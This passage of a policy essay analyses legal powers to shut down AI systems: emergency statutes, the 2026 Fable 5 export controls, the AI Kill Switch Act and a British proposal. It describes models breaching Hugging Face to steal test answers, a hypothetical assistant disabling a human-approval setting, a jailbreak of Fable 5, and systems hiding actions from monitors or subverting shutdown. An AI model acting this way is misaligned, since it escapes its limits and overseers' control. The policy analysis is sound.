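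Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled that kind of legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983, and Congress replaced it with a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and supporters lacked the two-thirds majority to override him. The Act therefore requires a supermajority to end an emergency if the president objects, whereas Ackerman's timetable requires growing support to continue one. Ackerman wrote that experience with the Act shows "the need for radical revision".

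Presidents who declare an emergency most often use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, usually to impose sanctions. It lets them block or regulate transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The threat must come wholly or largely from outside the United States. That would be hard to argue for a model that an American company trained and lost control of in Virginia, though copies running in a foreign data centre might qualify. The Act also exempts "informational materials", which could cover some of what an AI model produces.

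In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this Act does not let a president impose tariffs. The Act lets presidents "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this does not include a power to tax them. The decision weakens any argument that a general phrase in an emergency statute authorizes a drastic measure Congress never mentioned, such as shutting down an American company's AI system. But the ruling came a year after the first tariffs, and the government kept collecting them during the appeals even though lower courts had ruled against them by May 2025. An AI shutdown could begin and end in much less time.

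Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest existing law to an off switch for AI. If the president proclaims a national emergency, the government may close or take over radio stations. For wire communications, the president must proclaim a war or the threat of one, and may then close "any facility or station" or put it under government control, with compensation to the owner. Congress wrote the wire provision for telephones and telegraphs, and no court has decided how far it applies to the internet. Even a broad reading might cover only the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. Cutting them could stop a model from spreading, but it would keep running inside the data centre.

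None of these statutes was designed for a loss of control. A president would have to call it a foreign threat or a war, or find a narrower power elsewhere and interpret it broadly. Each label has its own consequences. For example, the wording of a 1934 statute could require a president to proclaim a threat of war just to disconnect a faulty system, which could alarm other governments.

### The PATRIOT Act

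Congress can also pass a new law during the crisis, as it did after September 11. President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the attacks. It expanded government surveillance powers and changed money laundering and immigration law. Earlier that month, the House Judiciary Committee had unanimously approved a compromise version with more safeguards. House leaders replaced it with a different text shortly before the vote, and few members had time to read the new one. The final bill passed the House 357 to 66 and the Senate 98 to 1.

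Much of the Act was older than the attacks, although people often cite it as the standard example of a law written in panic. Justice Department officials had wanted some of its provisions for years but had failed to get them through Congress. In its advice on AI crises, the think tank Chatham House similarly finds that crises mostly put existing mechanisms into effect and seldom create new ones. A government without an agreed AI plan may adopt whichever draft an agency already has, including one that legislators rejected when they had time to think.

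The Act's later history gives each side of the ratchet argument some support. A New Humanist essay on fear of superintelligence warns that "Panics fade, but laws linger." Sixteen of the Act's surveillance provisions had sunset clauses, which would end them on a fixed date unless Congress renewed them. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It repeatedly extended the other two, then let them lapse in 2020 after years of argument and a scandal over bulk collection of phone records. Posner and Vermeule could fairly say that the 2006 vote followed more than four years of debate and was hardly a panic. But by then agencies had built their work around the powers, and legislators were deciding whether to take them away.

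In *Locked Down*, Leicht concludes from the Act that Congress tends to hand more power to the executive when it legislates late, in reaction to events. He would rather see a modest AI law soon than a better one after a disaster. His argument is strongest for provisions that limit officials, because those are the hardest to add once people are frightened. It is weaker for new powers, which a frightened Congress will readily grant.

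### The Fable 5 export controls

The best recent example of improvisation in AI concerns misuse by people rather than a loss of control. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners to use in defending computer systems. The company received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

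According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either of two models without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The order applied "until further notice", and Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

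The letter didn't specify the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one and used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

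The government and Anthropic roughly agreed on this but disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case as put by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyberweapon and that Anthropic refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including some much weaker ones. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check either account.

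#### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly, mainly to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular customers in China. Commerce had never used one so broadly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions in the letter. One is a regulation about military-intelligence users in specified countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

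It is harder to say whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. But someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives only an answer, not the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

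Officials could reply that a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't count the release of finished software as this kind of export even though engineers can sometimes work out the source code from it. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls the framework plausible on its face. But he too doubts that remote use is an export, and notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access.

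#### How the controls ended

The order had no expiry date and set no conditions for lifting it. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick a letter (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) asking what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the law sets out for controls on emerging technology. On June 23 a company sued to challenge the order.

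Negotiation ended the controls before the courts had much chance to act. Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though the filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

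The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In his final letter, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5.

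The episode shows some of the strengths of improvisation. The government acted within days of the release and reversed itself in under three weeks, far sooner than any sunset clause in the PATRIOT Act took effect. Posner and Vermeule would expect this outcome, because a long ban on a leading American product would have caused political and commercial damage.

The order also did harm that a competent plan could have avoided. It locked out foreign engineers at Anthropic, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem, and the government took two weeks to let them back. In a real loss of control, this mistake could be disastrous. Because Lutnick gave neither evidence nor conditions, Anthropic had to negotiate its way out instead of showing that it had met a published standard. Anthropic had said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out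 in statute and based on technical facts.

Gross's model doesn't fit either, because he allows officials to act outside the law if they admit it and accept judgment, whereas Lutnick claimed ordinary legal authority in a private letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later defended the order before a House committee. He said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and had received no interagency review because such letters don't require one. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the administration's voluntary process for sharing new models before release.

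Critics of emergency powers predict this kind of lasting effect. The government has lifted the controls, but the threat that it will use them again gives a voluntary process some of the force of a licensing system that Congress never voted for. Other companies were already under pressure in June. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*, reports that OpenAI had limited the release of its next model at the White House's request but said that this shouldn't become the long-term default.

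### Whether a written plan would replace the improvised powers

Chatham House recommends contingency powers with predefined triggers, judicial limits and strict transparency. If Lutnick had used a law like that in June, he would have had to state what he had found and when the order would end. But he could also have chosen not to use it and sent the same export control letter. Unless Congress says otherwise, a new emergency statute adds to the powers officials already have, and they can choose the one with the fewest conditions.

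Congress has tried once before to rule out alternatives to a written procedure. In 1978 it made its statutory procedures the only lawful way to wiretap for foreign intelligence. After September 11 President Bush secretly authorised wiretaps without the required court orders, and the programme ran for years before newspapers revealed it. The exclusivity rule was still one reason why senior Justice Department lawyers threatened to resign over parts of the programme in 2004, and the president changed the programme in response. Posner and Vermeule can cite the secret wiretaps as proof that statutes don't bind presidents in a crisis, but the 1978 statute did help to constrain this one.

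An AI law could contain a similar rule, barring officials from using export licences, sanctions or the communications statute to shut down a domestic AI system unless they also meet the new law's requirements for evidence, expiry and court review. Agencies will resist this because they value flexibility, and their concern is reasonable, since no drafter can foresee every emergency. A narrow exception could let officials act first under any existing power, provided they bring the order under the new rules within a few days. Without the rule, the limits in a loss-of-control plan would apply only when officials chose to use the plan.

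## Setting the trigger and the limits of a shutdown order

A shutdown law improves on a private letter from the Commerce Department only if it makes clear when officials may act and when they must stop. Most of the problems in the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) come from a few definitions.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The copy on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days before the disclosure, so the sponsors had probably settled the text before they knew about the breach. This weighs against the concern, reported by Reason, that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident. It would also explain why the bill fits the breach so badly.

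### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill covers AI systems developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that operate such a system, or a product built on one, offer it to others as an online service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

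These tests spare small firms, but money is a rough measure of danger. A laboratory that trained a powerful model and used it only for its own research would earn nothing from it and could fall outside the bill. A developer that gave its weights away could also fall outside the bill, although an order would achieve little there because the developer can't switch off copies on other people's machines. The cost test also weakens as computing gets cheaper, since a later developer could train an equally capable model for less than $100 million. A company that only rents out machines might not meet the tests either, so if a model copied itself onto those machines, the government might have no power to order the company to act.

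Officials could correct some of this, because the bill would require the secretary of Homeland Security to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that officials would also determine which incidents count, but the bill's text gives them no power to rewrite the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to get it right in the statute.

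### What counts as an incident

The secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident". It must happen outside red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and outside any other structured testing. Any of these events would qualify:

- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
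- Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Of the bill's categories, only the one for deaths and economic damage requires harm. The bill's examples of a loss-of-control scenario include a system that gains access to its own weights, subverts a shutdown mechanism or changes safety restrictions without authorization. *AI 'kill switch' Bill floated by US House lawmakers*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, described the scenario as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the bill's definition doesn't mention risk.

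Congress has a good reason not to require harm in every case. A system that disables its own off switch is dangerous before it hurts anyone, and a government that waited for ten deaths might act too late. But the same definition covers events that threaten nobody.

### Who decides and what an order can require

The secretary of Homeland Security makes the decision, acting through the director of the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The secretary must consult the secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence, but neither can block an order. The bill requires the secretary to "determine" that an incident has occurred but doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

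An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. It can require the company to stop inference (running the model to produce answers), cut off users or shut the system down. The bill also lists gentler measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. But the secretary only has to consider whether to require that companies be able to take these steps, and can order a shutdown without trying them first. The Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) calls this a graduated response framework, which overstates what the text guarantees.

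After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the records of how the system has operated. It must also tell users how the order affects them, as far as practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance through an audit or inspection. These duties are sensible because investigators need the evidence and customers need to know why a service has stopped. But preserving the weights also keeps the dangerous model in existence, so someone has to guard them.

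The bill as introduced in the US House of Representatives sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it. The secretary doesn't have to give the company reasons or evidence. Congress must receive a report on the incident and the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't require the secretary to publish it.

Nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from federal, state and local freedom of information laws. The exemption protects trade secrets and details that could help an attacker. It would also hide companies' incident reports, which outsiders would need to judge whether an order was justified.

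### The timetable for challenging an order

Suppose the secretary orders a shutdown at noon on March 1. The company must obey as soon as practicable, and the following deadlines apply:

| Deadline | What happens | Maximum penalty for defiance so far |
|---|---|---|
| March 3, noon | Last chance to petition the secretary to reconsider | $40 million |
| March 8, noon | The secretary must have answered a petition filed at the deadline; silence counts as refusal | $140 million |
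| April 30 | Last day to petition the federal appeals court in Washington | $1.2 billion |

The petition doesn't pause the order, and the official who issued it decides whether to change it. Silence counts as refusal, which stops the secretary from delaying a court case by never answering.

The company could go to court well before April 30 and ask the judges to suspend the order while they consider the case, since the rule against an automatic pause applies only to petitions to the secretary. But the bill sets no deadline for the judges. Courts also tend to defer to the executive on national security, and the bill's loose wording gives them little to check the decision against.

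The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. After 60 days, the maximum would be $1.2 billion. For a company that only just meets the revenue test, that is more than twice its annual revenue from the technology. The actual penalty could be lower, because the secretary must consider good-faith efforts to comply and must give the company notice and a chance for a hearing before imposing it. Still, few companies could afford to defy an order they thought unlawful, and most would shut down first and argue later. A government facing a runaway system needs companies to do this, but it also means a mistaken order would do most of its damage before a judge reviewed it.

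### Whether the bill covers the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model chained vulnerabilities in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's live systems. They reached a Hugging Face database and obtained answers to the test. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to this breach, but Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would cover it.

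OpenAI would have a serious argument that the bill does not cover the breach. The bill excludes incidents in structured tests, and the breach began inside one. OpenAI had also prompted the models to find and exploit weaknesses, so it could say that they pursued the goal it gave them by a route it hadn't expected. Adam Thierer takes a similar view of the facts, telling Reason that the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". Finally, the bill applies to companies that offer a system to others, and OpenAI had not yet offered the more capable model to anyone.

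The government could reply that the test ended when the models entered another company's systems. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment", and OpenAI did not control Hugging Face's database. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' skill, and stealing the answers defeated that purpose, so the theft could count as an unintended goal. The bill may also cover the unreleased model, because it defines a covered system only by its development cost, and OpenAI could already be a covered company because of the models it sells.

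The government's reading better serves the purpose of excluding tests, which is to let researchers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without reporting every success as an emergency. That purpose doesn't justify ignoring an attack on an outside company. But OpenAI's reading is at least as close to the wording, because "other structured testing" is undefined and need not take place in a controlled environment. A judge could reasonably accept either reading.

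A drafter could settle the matter in advance by specifying that the exclusion ends as soon as a system reaches a computer, account or network that the tester has no permission to use. The law could also state that it applies to a covered company's unreleased models.

Better wording would not have solved every problem in July. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source, so unless OpenAI had told the government privately, Homeland Security would not have known which company to order to stop.

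Lieu's office says the bill also addresses the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, but that event fits the bill's text even less well. Amazon's researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, and the model did what they asked. It caused no deaths and pursued no goal of its own. Lieu's office refers to models with "insufficient guardrails", but weak safeguards are not a covered incident under the bill. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department would probably still have used its export powers.

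### A harmless event that could count as an incident

Suppose a business uses an AI assistant to update its software. A setting requires human approval before the assistant changes certain files. The assistant turns the setting off, completes the update correctly and reports what it did. The business restores the setting an hour later, and nothing has gone wrong.

The developer could argue the assistant never pursued an unintended goal, because it was only trying to finish the update. But the bill lists changing safety restrictions without authorization as an example of a loss-of-control scenario. The secretary could treat that example as enough to make this a covered incident. The developer would then have to report it within 15 days, and the secretary would gain the power to issue an order.

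AI assistants exceed their permissions often enough that an official looking for a reason to act against a particular developer would soon find one. A judge would probably find a complete shutdown disproportionate, but the secretary could still order a lesser restriction or use the threat of an order in an unrelated negotiation. Many trivial reports could also distract officials from the few that matter.

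The trigger may therefore miss an attack on a real company while covering a changed setting that harmed nobody.

### The British proposal for last-resort powers

British MPs considered a similar power a month before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed adding it to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as new clause 12. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that he had the support of eleven other MPs and ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI rules. The government did not endorse the proposal.

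Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the clause. It would have allowed regulations letting a cabinet minister, the Secretary of State, order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Someone or something had compromised an important network or information system.
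- An AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to the compromise, whether by itself or under human control.
- The compromise carried a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger is much narrower than the American one. The assistant that changed a setting would not meet it, and neither would the Hugging Face breach without evidence of a far greater danger. The trigger covers likely harm, so a minister wouldn't have to wait for deaths. But it extends beyond loss of control to people who use AI to attack a network.

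The clause covers only AI systems that are already available to many people in the country or to providers of essential services, so it would not apply to a dangerous system that a developer had not released. The American bill might have the same gap. The clause's supporters seem to have missed this. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, said the clause would help if the government believed that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain.

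The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, giving reasons, and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data centres would have needed secure communication channels and regular emergency exercises. They could not have reopened until they had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. The clause set no expiry date.

The right of appeal is also weaker than Sobel suggested. He told MPs that any operator served with a direction would have an immediate right to apply to the High Court (Hansard, 2026). The clause gives that right only to operators against whom the minister uses enforcement powers, for example by closing premises after suspected non-compliance. An operator that obeyed the original order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which a court usually examines the lawfulness of a decision rather than its merits.

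Sobel told the Commons on June 16 that he would not push the clause to a vote. The minister recognised his concerns, but the government did not add the clause to its bill. In the same speech, the minister rejected changes about foreign-made communications parts, saying that the bill deliberately avoids singling out particular technologies. That reasoning would also count against a special power for AI. Hansard records that the Commons passed the bill that day, and it went to the House of Lords.

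The Lords debated the bill's principles on July 14. According to the government's description, quoted in Westminster Brief, the bill's own last-resort powers would let ministers direct regulators and regulated organisations when a cyber incident threatens national security. For example, ministers could require an organisation to remove an intruder from its network. The bill would also regulate large data centres and require organisations to report serious incidents within 24 hours, with a full report within 72 hours. The American bill allows 15 days. A Conservative peer complained that AI did not appear to feature in the legislation, but a power to deal with any intruder could still help against an AI system that had entered a regulated network.

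### How older emergency laws set their limits

Sobel cited the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 as a precedent for his clause. Part 2 lets the British government make temporary emergency regulations with nearly the force of an act of Parliament. The Act defines an emergency as something that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of energy supplies or communication systems, so a destructive AI system could qualify as an emergency.

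The government must also be satisfied that the emergency has happened or is about to happen, that new rules are necessary and urgent, and that existing law might not work well enough or quickly enough. Each rule must be proportionate to the part of the emergency it addresses. The regulations expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. They lapse sooner if either House of Parliament fails to approve them within seven days of receiving them.

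The Act that Sobel used as a precedent for new clause 12 is more demanding than the clause itself. It requires Parliament's consent, whereas the clause would have required only a report to Parliament. Ministers have also tended to avoid using the Act. During the Covid-19 pandemic, they relied on public health law and a new statute instead of making regulations under Part 2.

Canada's use of its Emergencies Act in 2022 shows what happens when judges examine an emergency decision closely. That February, truck drivers and others protesting Covid rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency on February 14, the first use of the 1988 Act. The government banned some gatherings and had banks freeze the accounts of people involved. It ended the emergency nine days after declaring it.

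The Act allows a declaration only if the government has reasonable grounds to believe that an urgent, critical and temporary situation exists that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. A public order emergency also requires a threat to national security, as defined in another statute. In this case, that meant serious violence against people or property for political ends.

In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the government had not met these conditions. Police had dealt with some blockades under ordinary law, and the economic damage did not amount to the kind of violence the definition requires. He also found that some measures violated constitutional rights. The Federal Court of Appeal upheld the ruling in January 2026.

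The Emergencies Act requires a public inquiry after every emergency. Paul Rouleau, the judge who led this one, applied the same test as Mosley but concluded, with some reluctance, that the government had met the threshold. Mosley acknowledged that he might have agreed with the ministers if he had been in their position at the time. A detailed definition doesn't guarantee agreement, but it gave both judges specific criteria to compare with the facts. A judge reviewing an order under the AI Kill Switch Act could find that an assistant's changed setting meets the definition, and would then have only the word "proportionate" to test everything else about the order.

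The Canadian courts were also slow. Mosley ruled almost two years after the emergency ended. His decision may make future governments more careful, but it came too late to help anyone who had needed the money in a frozen bank account. An AI company that won its case two years after a shutdown might have no customers left.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | New clause 12 | Civil Contingencies Act | Canadian Emergencies Act |
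|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required danger | A covered incident, often with no harm | Catastrophic risk from a compromised network | Serious damage, under way or about to happen | A national emergency that no other law can handle |
| Standard for the decision | The secretary "determines" | Reasonable grounds to believe | The government is "satisfied" | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| Expiry | None | None | 30 days | 30 days for a public order emergency |
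| Role of the legislature | Receives a report, with no deadline | Receives a report within seven days | Both Houses must approve within seven days | Either House can end the emergency by vote |

### Objections to the American bill and its sponsors' replies

Thierer doubts that officials could use a shutdown order quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The delay in publicly identifying OpenAI's models supports this view. An order would be more useful against a system that keeps running or spreading for days. The bill's supporters stress that no law currently guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems. The duty to maintain that ability would help even without a government order, because the company could act first.

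He also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum and stop competing to do better. This could happen if Homeland Security wrote a checklist and never tested whether the off switches worked. Regular drills would reduce the risk, but the bill doesn't require officials to verify a shutdown until they have ordered one.

Thierer says that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems and that strict rules could put American developers at a disadvantage. Reason compares AI with commercial drones, arguing that years of approvals and paperwork held American companies back while China came to dominate the market. The comparison is weak because the bill doesn't require companies to get permission before releasing a model. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, argues that developers able to control their systems will win customers in riskier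 markets. He may be right that customers will value that control, but a hospital or bank could still hesitate to depend on a model that one official could turn off without notice or an end date.

Thierer's objection about free speech deserves more attention from the sponsors. People use AI models to write and to find information, so shutting one down stops much lawful expression. In 2010, Congress considered an "internet kill switch" for severe emergencies but dropped it, partly because of fears about government control over speech. The AI bill neither authorizes nor forbids orders against particular opinions. A drafter could bar orders based on the views a model expresses and require every order to affect as few users as possible.

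Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring developers to have a guaranteed shutdown capability. Even if the poll is accurate, it doesn't show that voters want one cabinet secretary to control that capability on the bill's terms. Congress could require developers to maintain the capability without giving the secretary the power to order its use, or it could put much stronger limits on that power.

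Lieu's strongest argument for his bill is that the government had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June. But the bill does too little to make officials state their findings or to let someone check them.

### Choices for the drafter

The harm threshold should rise with the severity of the order. Officials could temporarily restrict one capability after clear evidence that a system had escaped its permitted environment or resisted shutdown, even if it had hurt nobody. A complete shutdown could require a reasonable likelihood of deaths, major damage to essential services or the loss of any practical means of stopping the system. Officials could still act on a bad forecast, because this threshold depends on expected harm, but they would have to say which harm they expected and why. Developers could report trivial permission breaches in a periodic summary.

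The standard of proof can rise with time. In the first hours officials will have incomplete logs and conflicting explanations, so "reasonable grounds to believe" is about all a drafter can demand. Officials should still write down the evidence and give it to the company. After several days they should have to show that the danger is more likely than not, using technical evidence that someone outside the department has examined. A fast-moving system could spread if officials had to produce that proof at the start, but without the later requirement they could keep a service closed for months on an early guess.

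The law should list steps of increasing severity and require officials to explain why a milder one would not work. In an accident, the appropriate step will often be to slow the model or switch customers to an earlier version. But if the system is working against its operators, gradual measures could give it time to copy itself, so the law should let officials order a full shutdown immediately, provided they record the reason. It should also require them to weigh the damage a shutdown would cause, since a hospital may depend on the model.

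Each order needs its own sunset clause, because a sunset on the statute alone would let an order run for years. Seven days would be a reasonable starting point for a shutdown, with longer renewals if the government presents new evidence. Some orders would need several renewals, and these could become routine, as they have for American national emergencies. Renewal should require evidence that the system can still cause serious harm, and the mere possibility of hidden copies should not be enough. The statute should also expire, perhaps after three or four years, because its definitions will become outdated quickly.

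Prompt review requires a deadline for the court as well as for the company. In ordinary American civil cases, a temporary restraining order issued without notice to the other side generally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason. A shutdown law could require the first full hearing within the same 14 days and keep the order in force in the meantime. Without access to classified evidence and independent technical advice, the judges would have little choice but to trust the department. A company that wins at that hearing should be able to restart its model without waiting for the rest of the litigation. Whether the government should also compensate the company is a separate question of property law.

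The report to the legislature should be due within seven days, as in the British clause, and should include the finding, the evidence and the gentler steps that officials rejected. Most of it should be public. An exception for national security is necessary, but it can easily weaken a promise of scrutiny, as the British cyber bill shows. In TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), an MP complains that a minister had first agreed that some part of Parliament could scrutinise even redacted directions. The government's later letter said that it would lay copies before Parliament by default, except where national security prevented it. A drafter can avoid this problem by naming a committee that must receive the full report in every case, and by requiring a public inquiry after any complete shutdown, as Canada does after an emergency.

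## Detecting a loss of control without general surveillance

A shutdown order is useless until somebody notices that a system has escaped. In July 2026, the first public warning about OpenAI's models came from Hugging Face, which the models had attacked. A plan with no means of detection would leave officials dependent on victims to report attacks. But detection also intrudes on ordinary life more than any other part of a plan.

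### How the demand for monitoring grows

Under the narrowest design, developers report their own incidents. In the United States, this would involve about half a dozen large companies. According to a mid-2026 Reuters count cited in Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI were letting the government test models early or had agreed to, and Meta was the only major American developer without such an agreement.

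A developer can report only what it sees, and its managers may hesitate to report something that could lead to a shutdown order. Once a model has copied itself to other machines, its activity no longer appears in the developer's logs. Planners therefore look to the companies that own data centres and rent out computing time.

Those companies know who pays for each machine and how heavily it is used, but they usually can't tell what the work is for. A heavy workload might be a weather forecast or a stolen copy of a frontier model. To tell the difference, investigators would want to see the model's inputs and outputs, which would mean monitoring its users too. Zhang and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, with continuous checks for dangerous or suspicious queries.

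Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. A filter that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of them would produce 80,000 false suspects a week from that product alone. Real cases would be very rare, so investigators would spend almost all their time on innocent people.

Even complete monitoring of commercial services would miss people who run a model themselves. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, so they have no logs of that use to report, and a user with suitable hardware doesn't need a cloud provider. In August 2025 OpenAI released an open-weight model that it said could run on a device with 16 gigabytes of memory, about as much as many laptops have. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads. Downloads greatly overstate the number of people,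 because one programmer may download a model many times, but there must still be far too many holders to inspect.

Detecting every misbehaving copy of a model would require monitoring personal computers or their owners. For now the case for doing so is weak, because models that fit on a laptop are much less capable than frontier models. The largest open-weight models still need a server with several specialised chips, which most people would have to rent, so officials can monitor those models through the companies that rent out the servers. But small models keep improving, and if one that could escape and do serious damage ran on hardware that millions of people own, the demand to detect every copy would set no clear limit on surveillance.

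### Bostrom's argument for monitoring everyone

The best-known case for general surveillance is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would, by default, destroy the civilisation that discovers it. People can't put a black ball back once they have drawn it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and batteries. Censorship would only delay the spread of the method, since other people could rediscover it. The materials are too common to restrict. Threats of punishment would stop most people, but he thinks that more than one person in a million might want mass destruction and be impossible to deter. In a country of 300 million, that would be more than 300 people, each able to destroy a city. The state could survive only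 by intercepting them during their preparations, which would require watching everyone.

Bostrom describes a form of general surveillance in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send a continuous recording to the cloud. AI software flags suspicious behaviour to human officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that if the yearly cost fell to about $140 a person, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of the world's economic output.

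Bostrom's argument about timing matters most for contingency planning. A government can't build a general surveillance system in the hours or days after a dangerous discovery becomes public, so it would have to build the system beforehand and keep it on standby. Bostrom acknowledges that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch the system on for its own purposes, but he argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. Supporters of written emergency powers use similar reasoning, but a standby surveillance system would be much harder to dismantle than a statute would be to repeal.

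He offers only one consideration in favour of surveillance, and its strength depends on how likely black balls are. He doesn't judge whether it outweighs other considerations. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. He suggests a design in which several independent parties must consent before anyone can use the system, and officials see only the information they need. He recommends starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain biology laboratories and identity checks on people who buy supplies for them.

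A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often misread Bostrom, who calls mass surveillance necessary only if a particular catastrophic technology appears. The complaint is fair but incomplete. Bostrom's timing argument gives governments a reason to build a surveillance system before they know whether such a technology exists, and critics can reasonably object to that.

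Bostrom's argument applies only partly to AI. He names AI among the technologies that might tempt rival states to strike first, but he doubts that watching citizens would help in that case and thinks it could even worsen conflict between states. A dangerous open-weight model that ran on any laptop would be closer to his nuclear example. But a frontier model that escapes from a data centre still needs powerful machines, which officials can monitor without watching the whole population.

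In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. His doubt weakens the case for building anything in advance, but it would be of little help if a black ball did turn up.

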